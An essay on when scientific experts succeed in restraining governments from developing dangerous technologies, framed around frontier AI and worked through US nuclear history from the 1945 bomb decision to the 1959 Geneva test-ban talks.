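# When technical experts can restrain state decisions on dangerous AI development

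## What counts as expert influence on a state, and what is thought to decide it

Governments that could build a dangerous technology sometimes decide not to build it, build less of it, or accept outside inspection. Scientists have often influenced these decisions. Since the 1940s, physicists, biologists and chemists have pressed governments to limit nuclear weapons, missile defences, biological weapons, genetic engineering and the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Some of their proposals became treaties, but some of the scientists lost their government roles. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are now asking for similar limits on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

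In the early 1990s, political scientists developed a common vocabulary for expert influence on states. Their work rests on the ideas that governments turn to experts when they are uncertain, and that a country's political institutions determine which experts reach the government and what becomes of their advice.

### Restraint and the levels of influence

State restraint means a government's decision to forgo, delay or limit a technology it could pursue, or to put it under outside checks. So a country without the money or skill to build a weapon shows no restraint in going without it. A one-year moratorium is a modest form of restraint because it delays the technology.

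Experts can affect a state's decision at three levels. They can put an option on the agenda, change what the government decides, and help keep a limit in force after the crisis or leader behind it has gone. Setting the agenda is already a form of power. In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) points out that experts narrow leaders' choices when they declare some options unworkable. But a president can read a proposal and reject it, and a government can adopt a moratorium and drop it two years later. Evidence of influence at one level therefore proves little about the others.

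### Testing for influence

The basic test of expert influence is whether the state would have acted differently without the experts. If generals already thought a weapon useless, the government might have dropped it anyway, in which case the scientists who opposed it agreed with the decision but did not change it.

Haas describes the research needed to show such influence as straightforward but painstaking. The investigator identifies the experts, establishes what they believed from their early publications, testimony and speeches, and traces what they did and whom they persuaded at particular times. The investigator then identifies the credible outcomes that the experts' influence ruled out, and considers other explanations for the same decision. Haas also calls for comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing policy before, during and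 after their involvement.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied Soviet security policy from the 1950s onward, made similar comparisons. He explains in a note to *The paradox of state strength* (1995) that he compared issues on which scientists were active across borders with issues on which they were not, and moments that offered an opening for change with moments that did not. He also included cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate, which is important because researchers cannot learn what separates success from failure by studying successes alone. Many scholars have not taken this precaution. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research in the field still dealt narrowly with groups of scientists and examined single cases, which leaves the investigator only an imagined history to compare each case with.

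Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes seek expert advice to justify a policy they already want. The experts then work out the details and rally support, and if the policy fails, the leader can shift some of the blame to them. Leaders can also cite the experts' figures to justify waiting, and so leave the problem to their successors.

To tell whether experts influenced a leader or only provided cover, it helps to know whether the leader held the position before the advice arrived, kept listening once the advice became inconvenient, and lost any support from the army, allies or voters by following it. Experts' wording in the final policy is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because experts recruited as cover also write the details.

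It is not always possible to tell whether experts shaped a policy or only helped a leader justify it. Haas warns that experts brought in for political reasons may take a policy well beyond what the leader intended. Thomas Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, studied the advisers of Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985. He found that their ideas turned a general unease about foreign policy into a definite programme and also gave Gorbachev a justification for it. He judged the two effects impossible to separate, and conceded that his evidence was not enough to support a causal claim about Soviet decisions. A workable standard is to count experts as influential if the scope, timing or durability of the decision would have been different without them, even if the leader had motives of his own.

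### Epistemic communities and the demand for advice

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how policy would change it;
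- tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing evidence;
- a policy aim, to which they apply their competence in the belief that people will be better off for it.

A group must have all four to count as an epistemic community. Haas classes economists as a whole as a profession because they share methods but not a cause, though the Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. An interest group has a cause but is not committed to a particular account of how the world works. Under Haas's demanding test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. The definition does not require the experts to be right. Haas set out to explain the political influence of expert consensus and left aside whether the advice was correct, so a community could restrain a state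 because of a mistaken belief.

The definition fits real groups loosely. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American community with a key role in the idea of nuclear arms control, but describes it as several factions that shared some ground against common rivals, so full agreement is evidently not necessary. Risse-Kappen hesitated to apply the term to Gorbachev's advisers because values united them more than causal knowledge did, other Soviet officials disputed their competence, and they gained recognition as experts only when Gorbachev began to rely on them. If "recognized" means recognized by the ruler, the definition becomes circular, because it includes only experts the ruler already relies on. It is safer to read it as recognition by fellow specialists.

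Governments have reason to listen to experts because states are, in Haas's phrase, "uncertainty reducers as well as power and wealth pursuers". He means the uncertainty that arises when a state's success may depend heavily on what other states choose, as in avoiding nuclear war, or when an action may have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate, as with damage to the ozone layer, which Haas studied. Leaders then need an account of how a physical or social process works and where each course of action would lead, which specialists can supply and intelligence about a rival's intentions does not.

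Leaders do not always notice that they lack such an account. According to Haas, institutions often break their habits only after a crisis or shock, which can be a scientific finding reported in the newspapers. At such moments leaders may be unsure even what is in their own political interest, which gives experts a chance to help define it.

Contributors to Haas's volume disagreed about when leaders defer to experts. Those who drew on organization theory expected leaders to defer to whoever could give credible technical advice, which would mean that a sufficiently worried government will hear the case for a limit whatever its ambitions. Those who drew on the study of politics expected leaders to defer only to advice that served ends they already had. On that view, experts would succeed mainly where restraint already serves the aims of someone in power.

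Haas's own survey of earlier research gives the political view a good deal of support. Studies of American science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. When the evidence was ambiguous and experts were divided, governments tended to decide on political grounds. Expert consensus does not always favour cooperation either. When experts came to agree that international commodity agreements would bring no joint gains, the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed.

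### Two hurdles

The same advice can fare differently in different countries. Uncertainty cannot explain this, though it may explain why a leader wants advice. Risse-Kappen studied a loose network of peace researchers, arms control specialists and centre-left politicians who promoted much the same proposals in the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. One proposal was "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only together. The results varied widely, and he traced the variation to two hurdles. Experts must gain access, so that they can put their case to the people who make the decision, and they must then build a winning coalition, meaning enough support among those with power to carry the policy through.

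The height of each hurdle depends on what he called domestic structure, meaning how a country's political institutions connect to its society. The concept covers formal organizations and decision rules, the networks that link officials with outside groups, and the lasting values of the political culture. He now publishes as Thomas Risse and reprinted the full comparison as a chapter of *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017).

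In the United States, experts could easily reach decision-makers through Congress and rival departments. Building a coalition was harder, because alliances shifted often and many players could block a proposal. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake-monitoring stations near both countries' main nuclear test sites. The stations undercut a major American objection to a test ban, that nobody could verify it. The House of Representatives voted for a one-year moratorium, but the Reagan administration, Republicans in Congress and leading Democrats together defeated it.

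West Germany had fewer points of entry. Ideas had to pass through strong parties, churches and trade unions accustomed to compromise, and common security took about ten years to become policy. By then it had support from the centre-left to the centre-right, and Risse expects limits that come out of such a system to last longer. In the Soviet Union the experts had to persuade only the leadership. They achieved almost nothing under Leonid Brezhnev, but under Gorbachev common security influenced policy less than four years after its main international statement.

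### The paradox of centralized states

According to Evangelista's *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), the scholars who first wrote about influence across borders in the 1970s assumed that outsiders would have most effect in democracies and on matters remote from national security. A secretive, authoritarian state directed by a single ruling party seemed the least promising target, so the Soviet result would have surprised them.

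Evangelista (1995) argued otherwise in *The paradox of state strength*. He held that experts have difficulty gaining access to a centralized state, but that the state carries out the advice that reaches its leaders. As part of his evidence, he noted that after Soviet institutions loosened in 1989, advocates of disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them implemented. His epigraph, a remark by the former Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, suggests that this happened because orders from above work only where common interest, or obedience and fear, ties those below to the centre.

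The claim is easier to examine as a multiplication:

chance of restraint = chance of access × chance of adoption given access × chance that the limit lasts

Here, "lasts" means "is still in force ten years later". The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Access | Adoption given access | Lasts | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open state | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Closed state | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
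| Closed state, receptive leader | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The two closed states differ only in access, which makes restraint twelve times as likely in the one with a receptive leader. The paradox is that if this state opens up and comes to resemble the open one, access rises from 0.60 to 0.90 but the chance of restraint falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

The advantage is fragile, however. On these figures, receptive leaders would have to hold power nearly a third of the time for the closed state to match the open one over the long run. The table also gives limits the same chance of lasting everywhere, which overstates the closed state's result if a successor can cancel a limit as easily as the leader imposed it. If the chance of a limit lasting there were 0.20, the result even under a receptive leader would be only about 0.10.

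The counterfactual test requires a further correction. If the open state would have adopted the limit 15 times in 100 without any advice, the experts account for only 5 of the 20 points in the adoption column, and their contribution to lasting restraint falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. The same multiplication applies whatever the experts want, so advisers who favour building a weapon gain just as much from a leader who can act alone.

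### Authority and information

A state can be "centralized" in two ways. It can centralize authority by leaving the decision to one leader or office, and it can centralize information by using secrecy or control of publication to restrict the technical facts to those who decide. A democracy that classifies its weapons research may divide authority among a president, a legislature and courts while limiting the facts to a small group. A dictatorship may reserve every decision for one person and still let its scientists publish freely on a subject it considers harmless.

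Concentrated authority gives experts fewer people to persuade, but it also makes failing to reach those people matter more. Concentrated information divides experts into insiders, who are not allowed to repeat what they know, and outsiders, who can speak but may not know enough to be convincing, so legislators and journalists have trouble judging between them. Secrecy can also leave a leader dependent for information on the agencies that want the weapon, which makes an independent source valuable if the leader will listen to it. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), concluded that foreign and Soviet scientists at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they supplied information as well as ideas to a closed society.

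### Five questions for every case

The theories and their weak points suggest five questions to put to any episode in which experts sought restraint.

1. **Did the experts agree?** A split lets a government choose the advice it prefers. Adler's factions suggest that agreement on the main point may be enough.
2. **Who controlled their access?** Advisers who depend on one official can lose their hearing when that official leaves or loses interest.
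3. **Had they a second venue?** This is a place outside the executive where experts can make their case, such as a legislature, a court, the press or a foreign government. It gives them somewhere to go after a refusal, provided that secrecy leaves them free to speak.
4. **What did restraint cost the state?** Giving up a weapon that nobody wants is cheap, and experts deserve less credit for it. Haas cites a study of postwar economic planning in which specialists' agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict.
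5. **Could compliance be checked?** Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. Without it, a government that accepts the experts' account of the danger may still refuse to stop, for fear that a rival will continue in secret.

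## The atomic and hydrogen bombs in the United States, 1945 to 1954

American scientists tried three times between 1945 and 1950 to persuade their government to hold back on nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1945, some of the scientists building the atomic bomb asked the government not to use it on Japan without warning. In 1946 a group of advisers designed a system of international control, and in 1949 the government's senior nuclear advisers opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All three attempts failed, even though the scientists' access had improved greatly since 1945, when the dissenters were project employees who had to send their objections through the army. The dissenters in 1949 were official advisers, and their report went to the president.

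### The decision to use the atomic bomb, 1945

The Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bomb, had finished most of its work by early 1945, and its scientists began to discuss what would follow the war. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the project, took his worries about an arms race to James Byrnes, who was close to the president and would soon be secretary of state. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's recollection that Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union "more manageable". Byrnes wanted the bomb for this advantage, which Szilard feared would start an arms race.

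On 11 June a committee of seven Chicago scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, addressed a report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the American monopoly for only a few years. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The United States, with its people and industry concentrated in a few large cities, would then be an easy target.

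Franck's group argued that a surprise attack on Japan was unwise whether or not international control was possible. If control was possible, the attack would destroy the trust it required, so the government should first demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If control was not possible, the attack would start the arms race sooner than necessary, and the United States would do better to stay quiet and extend its lead. The group admitted that in this second case the public might not pay for further work without a demonstration, and the country could then lose its lead by waiting.

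The Franck Report came too late. The Interim Committee, which Stimson had formed to advise on atomic policy, had agreed on 1 June to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, and according to Byers, historians believe that President Harry Truman made the decision that day. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to Stimson with a covering memo that played it down. Byers found that Compton wrongly claimed the report overlooked points it had discussed, including the lives the bomb might save.

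Compton also sat on the Interim Committee's scientific panel with three other physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, told Stimson that scientists disagreed about how the bomb should first be used. The panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, although the bomb's use was one. It also advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand. Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The government took the advice that matched its existing plan and largely ignored the rest, which suggests that the panel had little influence of its own.

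Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), it went from Szilard to Compton, then to the army officer Kenneth Nichols and on to Groves, who did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

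Secrecy also limited who could sign. Groves let workers know only what their jobs required, so many did not know they were making a bomb. At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, military authorities stopped the petition, saying it revealed that a usable weapon existed. The physicist Edward Teller planned to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure.

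A July poll of 150 Chicago scientists gives some idea of opinion inside the project. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported that 23 (15 per cent) favored using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 69, preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The remaining 58 wanted a demonstration elsewhere or no use at all. The most popular answer was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an attack on a city.

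### The plan for international control, 1946

After the war, scientists could influence policy through official roles instead of petitions. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The committee assigned the drafting to consultants led by Oppenheimer. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

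The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the dangerous stages of production. The authority would take on only work that was dangerous to international security. Nations would carry out safer activities under licence, and other research would remain as free as possible. The consultants proposed ownership partly because inspectors who only policed other people's plants would fall behind in the science and might not recognize a threat, as Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. Ownership would also simplify verification, since any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its operators claimed.

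The government then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept much of the design but added sanctions against violators and removed the great powers' veto over them. The United States would start to destroy its bombs only after the system was in place. President Truman decided what the country would offer. Asked on 14 June 1946 whether the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the scientists had drafted, set out American policy, he said it did not and pointed to his own directive to Baruch, according to a press conference transcript at the Truman Library (1946).

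The Soviet Union countered by proposing the opposite order, with disarmament first and controls afterwards. Each country feared that the other would keep or build bombs during the transition. Oppenheimer later called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Summerscales reports that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the earlier report.

The consultants' version might also have failed. Stalin was already building a bomb with the help of spies at Los Alamos, and his government strongly resisted foreign inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They study the episode for lessons about AI, though Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that many critics dispute this use of nuclear history.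 The scientists did clearly influence the agenda, since the United States formally offered to give up its monopoly on the bomb under a plan that was largely theirs.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 and 1950

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and an American aircraft soon detected the debris. Some officials and scientists wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. In this weapon an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. Deuterium was cheap, and a designer could make the explosion larger by adding more.

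The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, asked its nine outside advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of them met in Washington at the end of October, chaired by Oppenheimer. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

No one at the meeting would endorse a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing it within five years at better than even. Members objected that only a full test could show whether a design worked, that the cost was uncertain, and that using the weapon would exterminate civilians on a far greater scale than before. They also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and high-priority studies of how to produce more bomb material. They believed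 the country could remain heavily armed without the hydrogen bomb.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes a calculation that Lee DuBridge, one of the eight, made in December to support this view. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy about 100 times the area. But DuBridge thought that 30 atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. Making one Super would use the material and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs. After allowing for further costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

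The eight disagreed about what the government should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, DuBridge and Harvard president James Conant, wrote in a majority annex that the United States should never produce the weapon. They argued that American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply even if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi wrote a minority annex that called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied an American promise not to build it to a pledge by other nations. They believed existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

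Galison and Bernstein point out gaps in this advice. It is unclear why Fermi and Rabi needed a Soviet pledge if atomic bombs were a sufficient reply. The committee also did not explain why it had approved slow research on the Super since 1947 and now wanted none. Oppenheimer had written to Conant on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant's firm opposition apparently changed Oppenheimer's mind within nine days. A Pentagon official complained that the advisers had objected only when someone proposed to speed up the work.

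Supporters of the bomb had started earlier. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, sent his colleagues, Congress and the White House a memorandum calling for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. Five days later Lawrence and his fellow physicist Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Teller lobbied colleagues at Los Alamos and talked with members of McMahon's committee. Rabi later accused the bomb's supporters of breaking the rules, but Oppenheimer was lobbying too, and he had an official channel that they lacked.

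McMahon chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a small group of senators and representatives with access to nuclear secrets. The committee was the obvious place for experts to turn after the executive branch had refused them, but in this dispute it helped those who wanted the hydrogen bomb. McMahon told Truman he saw no moral difference between one hydrogen bomb that devastated 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same.

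The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent Truman their views in November 1949 (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). He, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed developing the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first. If that failed, they wanted to develop the bomb, provided the military agreed. Dean feared that renunciation would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. All five commissioners considered public discussion inevitable and desirable.

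After a senator accidentally mentioned the Super on television and the *Washington Post* carried the story on 18 November, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to speak publicly about it. This silenced the committee, whose members knew the most about the case against the bomb. Outside scientists could still speak, and two prominent ones, Arthur Compton and the chemist Harold Urey, publicly supported building the bomb. Most members of Congress and the public had to judge from leaks and speeches, and the advisers' report remained classified until 1974.

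Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, by then secretary of state, whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Johnson favoured it, so Acheson's view was likely to decide the matter. Acheson heard Oppenheimer privately but could not see how an American example would persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. On 31 January 1950 the three officials recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. His public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), presented the decision as a continuation of existing work. The same day he ordered Lilienthal to release no further official information without his approval.

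### The Oppenheimer hearing, 1954

Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser after this defeat. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges concerned his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a closed hearing in April and May 1954, the commission's lawyer questioned him about the majority annex. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* includes an exchange in which Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the whole programme, not only a crash effort.

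A three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld that result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, with Smyth dissenting. The board's majority counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him, while the commission's majority relied on his character and associations, including lies he had told security officers during the war. His advice was therefore only part of the case against him, but other advisers could see that an official recommendation might be used years later as evidence that they were unreliable. In the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg 2002), Rabi tells the board that the government already had a simpler remedy: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision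 because the commission had followed a flawed process that broke its own rules.

### Secrecy, divided experts and the Soviet Union

Many opponents of the hydrogen bomb blamed secrecy for their defeat, and a poll from the days around Truman's announcement partly supports them. Galison and Bernstein report that 73 per cent of respondents favoured the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, but about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding. Fermi and Rabi had taken a similar position in their annex, which the public could not read. An open debate might therefore have led to a delay and an offer to Moscow, but probably not to the permanent renunciation that the committee's majority wanted.

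Centralization of authority explains less. Truman made the final decision on the hydrogen bomb alone, but McMahon's committee, the Joint Chiefs and most of the public were pushing him to build it, and Congress would very likely have approved it in a vote. In 1945 a few officials held both the authority and the information, and army officers controlled where the petition went. But Byrnes had already heard Szilard's case and rejected it, and the Interim Committee had made its recommendation before the petition existed. Secrecy denied the Chicago scientists a hearing, but there is little sign that a hearing would have changed the decision.

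Expert disagreement mattered more in 1949 than in 1945. In 1945 the scientific panel endorsed a decision that officials had already made, whereas in 1949 Lawrence and Teller gave McMahon technical support he could use against the government's own advisers. But this disagreement does not explain Acheson's position. He objected that the Soviet Union would not respond to restraint, and scientists could not have settled that question for him even if they had all agreed.

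The best-known evidence for Acheson's side came from Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later tried to restrain his own government. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he judged that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building the weapon. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so this was an informed inference. It fits the timing, since Soviet physicists were working on the hydrogen bomb before Truman announced his decision. Alvarez remembered Oppenheimer predicting, at a lunch during the October meeting, that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the United States did not. Sakharov's judgment counts heavily against that prediction.

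Critics of Truman's decision reply that the United States could have waited even if Stalin had gone ahead. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, made this case in the 1970s. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in August 1953, yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the 500-kiloton atomic bomb that the United States had tested the previous November. The Soviet Union did not test a true multi-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955. If the United States had begun a crash programme only after the 1953 test, it would still have had a much larger atomic arsenal than the Soviet Union while it caught up. York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

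Truman did not have York's later knowledge of the Soviet test dates and yields. He also had reason to distrust reassuring estimates, because Los Alamos had planned its work assuming that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb until 1952.

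## Nuclear testing and missile defence in the United States, 1957 to 1983

Three years after the Oppenheimer hearing, scientists who wanted limits on nuclear weapons gained better access to the president than ever before. They used it to argue for a ban on nuclear tests and, in the 1960s, against building missile defences. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved American and Soviet tests underground but did not stop them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 came much closer to what the scientists wanted. Their standing in the White House was already falling when President Richard Nixon signed it, however, and he abolished their advisory committee the next year.

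### A science committee in the White House

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could have carried weapons to Western Europe. Eleven days later President Dwight Eisenhower met a group of science advisers that Truman had set up in 1951 but never consulted. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, recounts that I. I. Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and was a friend of Eisenhower's from Columbia University, urged the president to appoint a science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower accepted both ideas, and by December Killian was the science adviser, supported by the new President's Science Advisory Committee.

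Eisenhower had been interested in a test ban since the mid-1950s, but his advice had come mainly from people who ran the weapons programme. Teller, Lawrence and Strauss, who still chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, all told him to keep testing. Killian did not have to clear his views with them. In *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, he summarized the technical side of the test-ban talks and noted that he had not coordinated the summary with the State Department, the Defense Department or the commission.

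Early in 1958 Killian appointed a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe to study whether the United States could monitor a nuclear test ban. Its members included officials from the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency and scientists from both weapons laboratories. According to the panel's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, with mobile inspection teams and some overflights, could identify all but small underground tests. The panel could not agree whether a ban would help or harm the United States militarily.

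With one member dissenting, the Science Advisory Committee recommended a halt to testing, reasoning that the United States was ahead in warheads and a ban would preserve its lead. This was a military and political judgment that the panel's technical findings did not settle.

The government already had a diplomatic reason to want this advice. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) encloses a record of a meeting on 26 April at which Strauss and the deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, opposed a halt to testing and Killian answered them. Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that the country might lose Japan, Germany and Britain within a few years if it did nothing to show that it favoured reducing arms. He asked whether further refinement of nuclear weapons was worth "moral isolation". Eisenhower and Dulles therefore did not get the aim of a test ban from the committee,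 but its credible reply to the weapons laboratories probably brought forward the decision to negotiate.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick. But in April he proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter but then agreed to the proposal.

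The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led an American delegation that included Lawrence, who opposed a ban, and Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured one. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet side and brought a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The Americans brought only junior diplomats because Dulles expected the scientists to treat monitoring as a purely technical question.

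The experts first reviewed how to detect an explosion in each environment. Sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the atmosphere, and underwater sound would reveal tests at sea. A deep underground test would release no debris, so only seismic waves could reveal it. The experts had data from just one such test, Rainier, which the United States had conducted in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

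They then had to decide how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake the ground at some stations should first move down. The method works only if a station can pick out that first movement from the background trembling of the ground, which is hard when the source is small. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report the Western estimate that existing stations could identify 90 per cent of events of 20 kilotons or more, but only 5 per cent of events of one kiloton or more.

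The number of new stations therefore depended on how small a test the governments wanted to catch. The three main delegations offered different answers.

| Proposal | Monitoring posts | Performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Existing earthquake stations would be enough |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90 per cent of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170, plus 10 ships | Identify 90 per cent of events of 5 kilotons or more |

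The experts agreed on a system close to the British one. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions, and that inspectors would have to visit the sites. They did not agree on who would order an inspection. The Western scientists wanted one after every unidentified event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

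The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year and open negotiations on 31 October. All three powers rushed through a last series of tests, then stopped until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The pause was a real restraint, and the governments began it without any of the posts or inspections the experts had designed.

### New data and the big hole

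The last American series before the pause, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions, and the results undermined the Geneva agreement. The seismic signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as the Rainier data had suggested, and their first movement was harder to see. Government seismologists concluded that the experts' findings about five-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

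At that meeting, on 30 December 1958, officials considered a fallback proposal from the Atomic Energy Commission to ban only tests that others could detect, starting with those in the atmosphere, and leave underground tests for later. The Science Advisory Committee warned that this would deal with fallout but probably have little long-run effect on weapon development.

When American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side refused for months to discuss it. The scientists finally met again in November. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, went through the verbatim records and found that every scientist took his own country's side on the disputed technical points. They disagreed about the quality of the American seismographs and about whether to count readings from distances at which the earth's structure weakens the waves. These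 choices led them to different formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge as explosions get smaller. For one kiloton they give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this gap of about half a unit greatly changed the number of earthquakes a monitoring system would have to rule out. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year worldwide, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000 in their final report.

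A theory from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, did more damage to the talks. The physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would push on the rock without permanently deforming it. The seismic signal could then be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton one. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

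Bethe presented the theory in Geneva alongside Latter, although Bethe supported a test ban and Latter opposed one. Bethe accepted a result that hurt his own cause, as Haas expected members of an epistemic community to do. Few others at the 1959 talks met that standard so clearly, though Barth found no evidence that either government had ordered its scientists to distort their findings.

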